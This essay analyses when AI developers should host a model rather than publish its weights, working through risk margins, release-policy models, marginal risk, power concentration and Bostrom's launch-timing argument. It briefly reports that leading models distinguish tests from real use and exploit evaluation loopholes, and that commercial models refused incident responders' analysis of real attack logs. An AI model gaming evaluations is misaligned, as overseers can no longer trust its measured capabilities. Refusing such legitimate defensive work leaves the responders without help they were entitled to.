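Suppose researchers have agreed on a scale of dangerous capability. The limit is 100, the score at which serious harm becomes likely. Their test has a standard error of 4 points.

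One company keeps its model on its own computers. It improves the model by 14 points a year, tests it every two months and needs a month to strengthen its protections. The model can therefore gain 2.3 points between tests and another 1.2 while the company responds. The company can still restrict or withdraw the model after a miss, so it accepts a 10 percent chance of one. On a bell curve that means a z of 1.28, which adds 5.1 points for test error. The whole margin is:

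2.3 + 1.2 + 5.1 = 8.6

The company should therefore start strengthening its protections when a test puts the model at about 91.

Publishing the weights is a single decision about a finished model. No later test or response can help, so the allowance for them drops out. Instead, the company has to allow for what other people will add by training the model further or connecting it to better tools. Say that this is 6 points. The company can't recall the weights after a miss, so it accepts only a 1 percent chance of one. That raises z to 2.33 and the allowance for test error to 9.3 points:

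6 + 9.3 = 15.3

The trigger for withholding the weights is then about 85. A company with a model at 88 could keep hosting it but shouldn't release its weights.

Under the cost rule, accepting a 10 percent chance of a miss is right if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and a 1 percent chance if it is 99 times as bad. Moving from 10 percent to 1 percent adds 4.2 points to the gap between the two triggers, and allowing for later users' improvements adds another 6. Only the host needs a margin for testing and responding, and that 3.5-point margin narrows the gap to 6.7 points.

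### Changing the inputs

Each row of the table changes one input and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Hosted trigger | Publication trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 84.7 |
| Test error of 8 points | 86.2 | 75.4 |
| Limit itself uncertain, with a standard error of 5 points | 88.3 | 79.1 |
| Progress of 28 points a year | 87.9 | 84.7 |
| Six months to respond | 85.5 | 84.7 |
| Later users add 12 points | 91.4 | 78.7 |
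| 1% miss chance in both cases | 87.2 | 84.7 |
| 0.1% miss chance in both cases | 84.1 | 81.6 |

Doubling the test error moves the publication trigger by about 9 points, three times as far as cutting the tolerated chance to a tenth. Better tests would therefore do more than extra caution to let developers publish safely. If a host takes six months to respond, hosting loses almost all its advantage, and at about seven months the hosting trigger would be lower than the publication trigger.

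The 1 percent chance applies to a single release. Keeping the total risk at 1 percent over ten independent releases would require a standard of about 0.1 percent per release, which puts the publication trigger near 82.

A false alarm can be temporary. If better defences raise the limit by 5 points a year, the company with a model at 88 could publish it after about eight months.

### Which inputs are unknown

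A company can measure how long its own response takes and roughly estimate progress from past scores, although sudden jumps like the one in hacking in April 2026 make forecasts unreliable. The other inputs are much less certain.

Fisheries scientists can estimate a limit from stocks that have collapsed. No AI catastrophe has shown where the limit of 100 lies, so experts have to infer it from what they think an attacker would need.

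Repeating a test reveals random error but not a persistent tendency to underestimate. Tse and colleagues warn that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If that makes dangerous models look weak, the errors run in one direction, as they did when northern cod stocks were overestimated.

Developers can measure part of what later users will add by attacking their own model before release. According to Tse and colleagues, ordinary tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, while deliberately retraining it for harmful tasks gives a better idea of the upper bound. OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss before publishing the weights. But a developer can try only the methods that exist at the time, and people will still have the weights when better ones arrive. The 6 points in the example could turn out to be 2 or 20.

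The tolerated chance is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how people weigh a catastrophe against lost benefits. The figure of 85 is therefore not a basis for actual policy. The finding that the publication trigger is lower is more dependable, because it holds in every row of the table.

### Control at the source

The Montreal Protocol limited CFC production because governments could stop production long before they could repair the ozone layer. Developers can similarly filter a model's training data. If filtering reduced later users' gains from 6 points to 2, the publication trigger would rise from about 85 to 89, so filtering can also justify more openness. Researchers are also trying to confine selected abilities to separate modules during training, so that developers can leave those modules out of the published version. Tse and colleagues say this has worked only at small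 scale.

The comparison with ozone fails once a copy of the weights is public, because users can then make more copies themselves. Air samples revealed hidden CFC production, but no network of monitoring stations can measure the abilities of an unreleased model. Control at the source also has to cover every important source, and *Beyond the Binary* points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

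### Independent barriers and untested conditions

In a nuclear plant, an accident requires at least two unlikely, independent failures. An AI model's host can come fairly close to this standard. If refusal training and a separate filter each stop 99 percent of dangerous requests and fail independently, only one in 10,000 gets through.

Publishing both barriers with the weights gives much less protection against a determined attacker, who can remove them. The comparison with a plant is limited because attackers look for the weakest point, whereas leaks and worn tank walls are accidental. Tse and colleagues still recommend releasing filters with a model, because they prevent accidents and deter unskilled users. Barriers are more likely to be independent if different people control them. Filtered training data and compulsory checks on DNA orders are a better pair, since an attacker who restores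 the model's knowledge of biology still has to pass the DNA company's checks.

The other nuclear rule is to add margin when a plant differs from the systems that experimenters have tested. In principle, this works for AI too. A developer using a new training method might add 3 points, which would lower the publication trigger to about 82. But nuclear analysts can compare their calculations with hundreds of experiments that safely reached a k of 1. AI developers have no safe experiments at the limit, so they can't check whether 3 points is generous or far too little. Models, unlike uranium, may also behave differently when they are being tested.

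### A smaller allowance when recovery is doubtful

The US cap on deaths of marine mammals shrinks to a tenth of its full size for most endangered species. A developer could likewise tolerate a smaller chance of a miss for releases that are harder to reverse. It might accept 10 percent for hosted access, 3 percent for downloads by vetted users and 1 percent for public weights. With the same 6 points allowed for later improvement, the trigger for vetted downloads would be about 86.5.

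This is probably the most useful of the borrowed rules, because it requires only ranking the options by how reversible they are. But the two cases differ after the decision is made. Wildlife officials can count a population again and lower next year's cap, so the rule gets stricter as the danger grows. A developer that discovers a mistake after publishing a model's weights can tighten the rule only for its next model, so it has to make the whole reduction before there is any evidence from public use.

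### Whom withholding delays

These margins are based on the assumption that withholding a model keeps it from people who would misuse it, which Commey (2026) questions in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal the weights, copy a hosted model's abilities, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign equivalent. A volunteer who maintains widely used software usually can't do any of these, so withholding may delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop.

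Commey describes this with two substitution rates, one for sophisticated attackers and one for defenders. Each is the rate at which a group would find an adequate substitute if the developer withheld the model, and the average wait is 1 divided by the rate. The illustrative baseline is 0.95 a year for attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is:

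exp(−substitution rate × t)

After one year, 39 percent of attackers and 50 percent of defenders would still be waiting. If the model is equally useful to both, immediate release would therefore help defenders more. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, it would help attackers 3.7 times as much as defenders. Opportunistic attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, gain nearly its full value from a release under either set of rates.

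The threshold result comes from a simplified version of the model in which harm rises in proportion to capability. The faster sophisticated attackers can find substitutes, the less control achieves. There is at most one attacker rate at which the best choice switches from control to release:

threshold rate = discount rate × θ / (1 − θ)

If these attackers could never get a substitute, control would prevent all the harm they could do with the model, but it would also have drawbacks, such as weaker defences and lost benefits. θ is control's net advantage in that case, divided by the attacker harm it prevents. With Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year and a θ of 0.5, release is better if attackers would find a substitute within 2.9 years on average. With a θ of 0.9, they would have to find one within about four months on average. If opportunistic misuse or permanent losses push θ to 1 or above,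 control is better however soon attackers would find a substitute. If θ is zero or below, release is always at least as good.

### Four release policies

The full model compares four policies. Under controlled access, the developer hosts the AI model or restricts who can use it. A defender-first window gives selected defenders access before public release. The developer can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards that users can remove or with minimal restrictions. Publishing carries a one-time loss because nobody can recall the weights.

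Commey ran the comparison for 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, then repeated it with narrower and wider ranges.

| Policy | One-time loss at baseline | Welfare at baseline | Best policy, main ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | 0 | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Defender-first window | 0.38, delayed until publication | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.38 | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
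| Minimally restricted weights | 0.52 | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Safeguarded open release is most often the best policy. But one of the two policies that begin with restricted access is best in 49.6 percent of the main settings, so even these results support withholding the weights at first about half the time. In nearly a fifth of the cases where the window is best, the result is close to a tie.

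The shares depend heavily on the assumed ranges. Controlled access is best in 7.7 percent of settings with the narrow ranges and 32.3 percent with the wide ones, where its share is close to that of safeguarded release. Within the main ranges, its share rises from 2.5 percent in the quarter of settings with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.2 percent in the quarter with the most. Commey says the shares are not probabilities, so a policy that is best in 43.6 percent of the invented settings doesn't have a 43.6 percent chance of being right.

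The margin depends most on the assumed size of the one-time, permanent loss. At the baseline loss of 0.38 units of welfare, safeguarded release beats control by 0.347 units, so control would be better if the loss were above about 0.73. The main range for the loss stops below that threshold, at 0.65, but the wide range extends to 0.90. A 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss of 73 units would also be enough to reverse the result. That loss is about 75 times the total broad benefits of release (about 0.97 units), but people who favour wide margins usually have much larger losses in mind.

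Commey also keeps the discount rate at 0.35 throughout, which gives a harm five years away only 17 percent of its present weight. The model is a good guide to what a release review should measure, but it takes the harm from a catastrophe as an input and so can't show that the harm is small.

### Defenders who need the weights

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face gives Commey's argument some support. The company's response team wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers.

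One incident doesn't show how often this happens, or that every powerful model must be public. Commey suggests emergency responders could keep a vetted private copy, or hosts could offer them a special mode with strict logging.

Some defenders may also be unable to run a model whose weights are public. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running its Kimi K3 model, far more than a small hospital could afford. When Commey allows for delays in putting a model to use, immediate safeguarded release beats the defender-first window only if defenders can start using the model before sophisticated attackers do.

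Whether a window works also depends on how fast defenders and attackers move. In the model's baseline case, selected defenders take about five months on average to deploy protection. With a window of 1.72 years, the best length in the model, they have a 72 percent chance of finishing before attackers find a substitute. If defenders need two years and attackers three months, a one-year window succeeds only 11 percent of the time, and making it longer hardly helps. A window therefore needs deadlines for fixing software as well as a date for releasing the weights.

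### Marginal risk

Commey builds on a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, who argued for judging an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do with other available tools. If anyone can download a model that scores 90 on the illustrative scale, publishing another that scores 88 adds little danger, and withholding it because it scores above 85 would be a false alarm.

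That is a good argument for exempting models that merely duplicate public ones. It is weaker for the first model to pass the trigger, which has no public equivalent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations don't compare the two systematically.

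Models that differ little from one another can also all be dangerous. Zhang reports that on the biology test OpenAI used before releasing gpt-oss-120b, the best models scored within five percentage points of the estimated score for human experts. A developer could truthfully say that its model was no better than several others while all of them approached expert level. A fixed trigger would also stop danger from rising gradually through many releases that each add a little, at least among developers who follow it.

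Marginal risk can even be a reason for more caution, because a small addition to risk matters more if it is permanent. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives more weight to the harm a model adds than OpenAI did in previous releases, because the company can do little once the weights are public.

### Power that stays concentrated

Withholding weights may itself do lasting harm by leaving the most capable AI in the hands of a few companies and governments. Tse and colleagues list spreading power among the main benefits of openness, since more countries and organisations can then build, check and govern AI. A group that gains enough power from exclusive access might be able to stop others from ever catching up. The developer can still publish the weights later, but people without access may have no way to make that choice themselves.

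Under the illustrative trigger, if hosted models improve by 14 points a year and better defences raise the limit by only 5, the gap between the best hosted model and the best publishable one will grow by 9 points a year. This assumes that hosts can keep improving their protections and that every developer follows the rule. A wide margin combined with slow progress on defence could therefore restrict release permanently, even if everyone intended only to delay it.

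Developers may also favor restriction for commercial reasons. Commey notes that controlled access protects a company's subscription income and keeps its customers dependent on it, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Outsiders therefore have reason to check a developer's claim that a model is too dangerous to publish.

Stopping development has its own dangers. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, reduce democratic oversight and raise the risk of a coup. Enforcing a pause might also require a powerful apparatus of control.

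The cost rule can include such harms. If the risk of entrenched power made a false alarm ten times as bad as before, a miss would be about ten times as bad as a false alarm, down from 99. The tolerated chance would rise to about 9 percent, and the publication trigger would rise from about 85 to 89. Some margin would remain, mostly because of what later users can add.

Publishing weights is also an uncertain remedy for concentrated power. The largest models are most useful to organisations that already own a lot of hardware, and a company can gain power by making its open model the standard that others build on. Giving access to independent auditors, researchers and several competing hosts would spread some of the power while keeping the weights recoverable. But the hosts could still cut people off, so this answers only part of the objection.

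### Lives lost to delay

Bostrom also argues that waiting is itself dangerous. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might cure most diseases and reverse ageing. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

In the simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if they survive its launch. If the launch has a chance x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

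Bostrom then allows for safety research that reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year while people continue to die. Rearranging the formula for the best launch date gives a trigger:

acceptable risk = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which research reduces the risk. The table applies it to a starting risk of 50 percent.

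| Yearly reduction in risk | Launch once the risk is down to | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

An early launch is favoured when safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because most of the work is soon done. Bostrom's more detailed versions add discounting, better quality of life and aversion to risk. They also assume that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years, depending on test results, before full deployment. Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

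This argument applies more to halting development than to withholding weights. A host could use a superintelligent model to develop medicines without letting anyone download it. Publishing the weights early would save lives only if outsiders with their own copies sped up that work considerably. Bostrom's advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is also compatible with a wide margin just before an irreversible step.

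Waiting can carry AI risks too. Gan proposes that a month's delay is worthwhile if it removes more risk from later development than people face that month from the models already in use. Suppose the remaining risk is 10 percent and a month of research would cut it by a twentieth. The delay would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk, so it is worthwhile if existing models pose less risk than that during the month. The calculation assumes the developer later resumes at the same pace, but one that has gathered more computing power might go faster.

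The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. If each living person valued the survival of later generations as much as another 1,400 years of their own life, and those generations were safe without superintelligence, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's simplest calculation would fall from 97 to 49 percent. If they valued it as much as another 140,000 years, the acceptable risk would fall to about 1 percent. Bostrom acknowledges this limit and leaves future generations for later work, but Häggström thinks policymakers may take the numbers literally anyway.

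Häggström also doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for a thousand-year life. He wants consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. Such consent would be very hard to obtain, and people who are dying now could reply that nobody asked them about a delay either. Still, unlike a patient offered risky surgery, nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.
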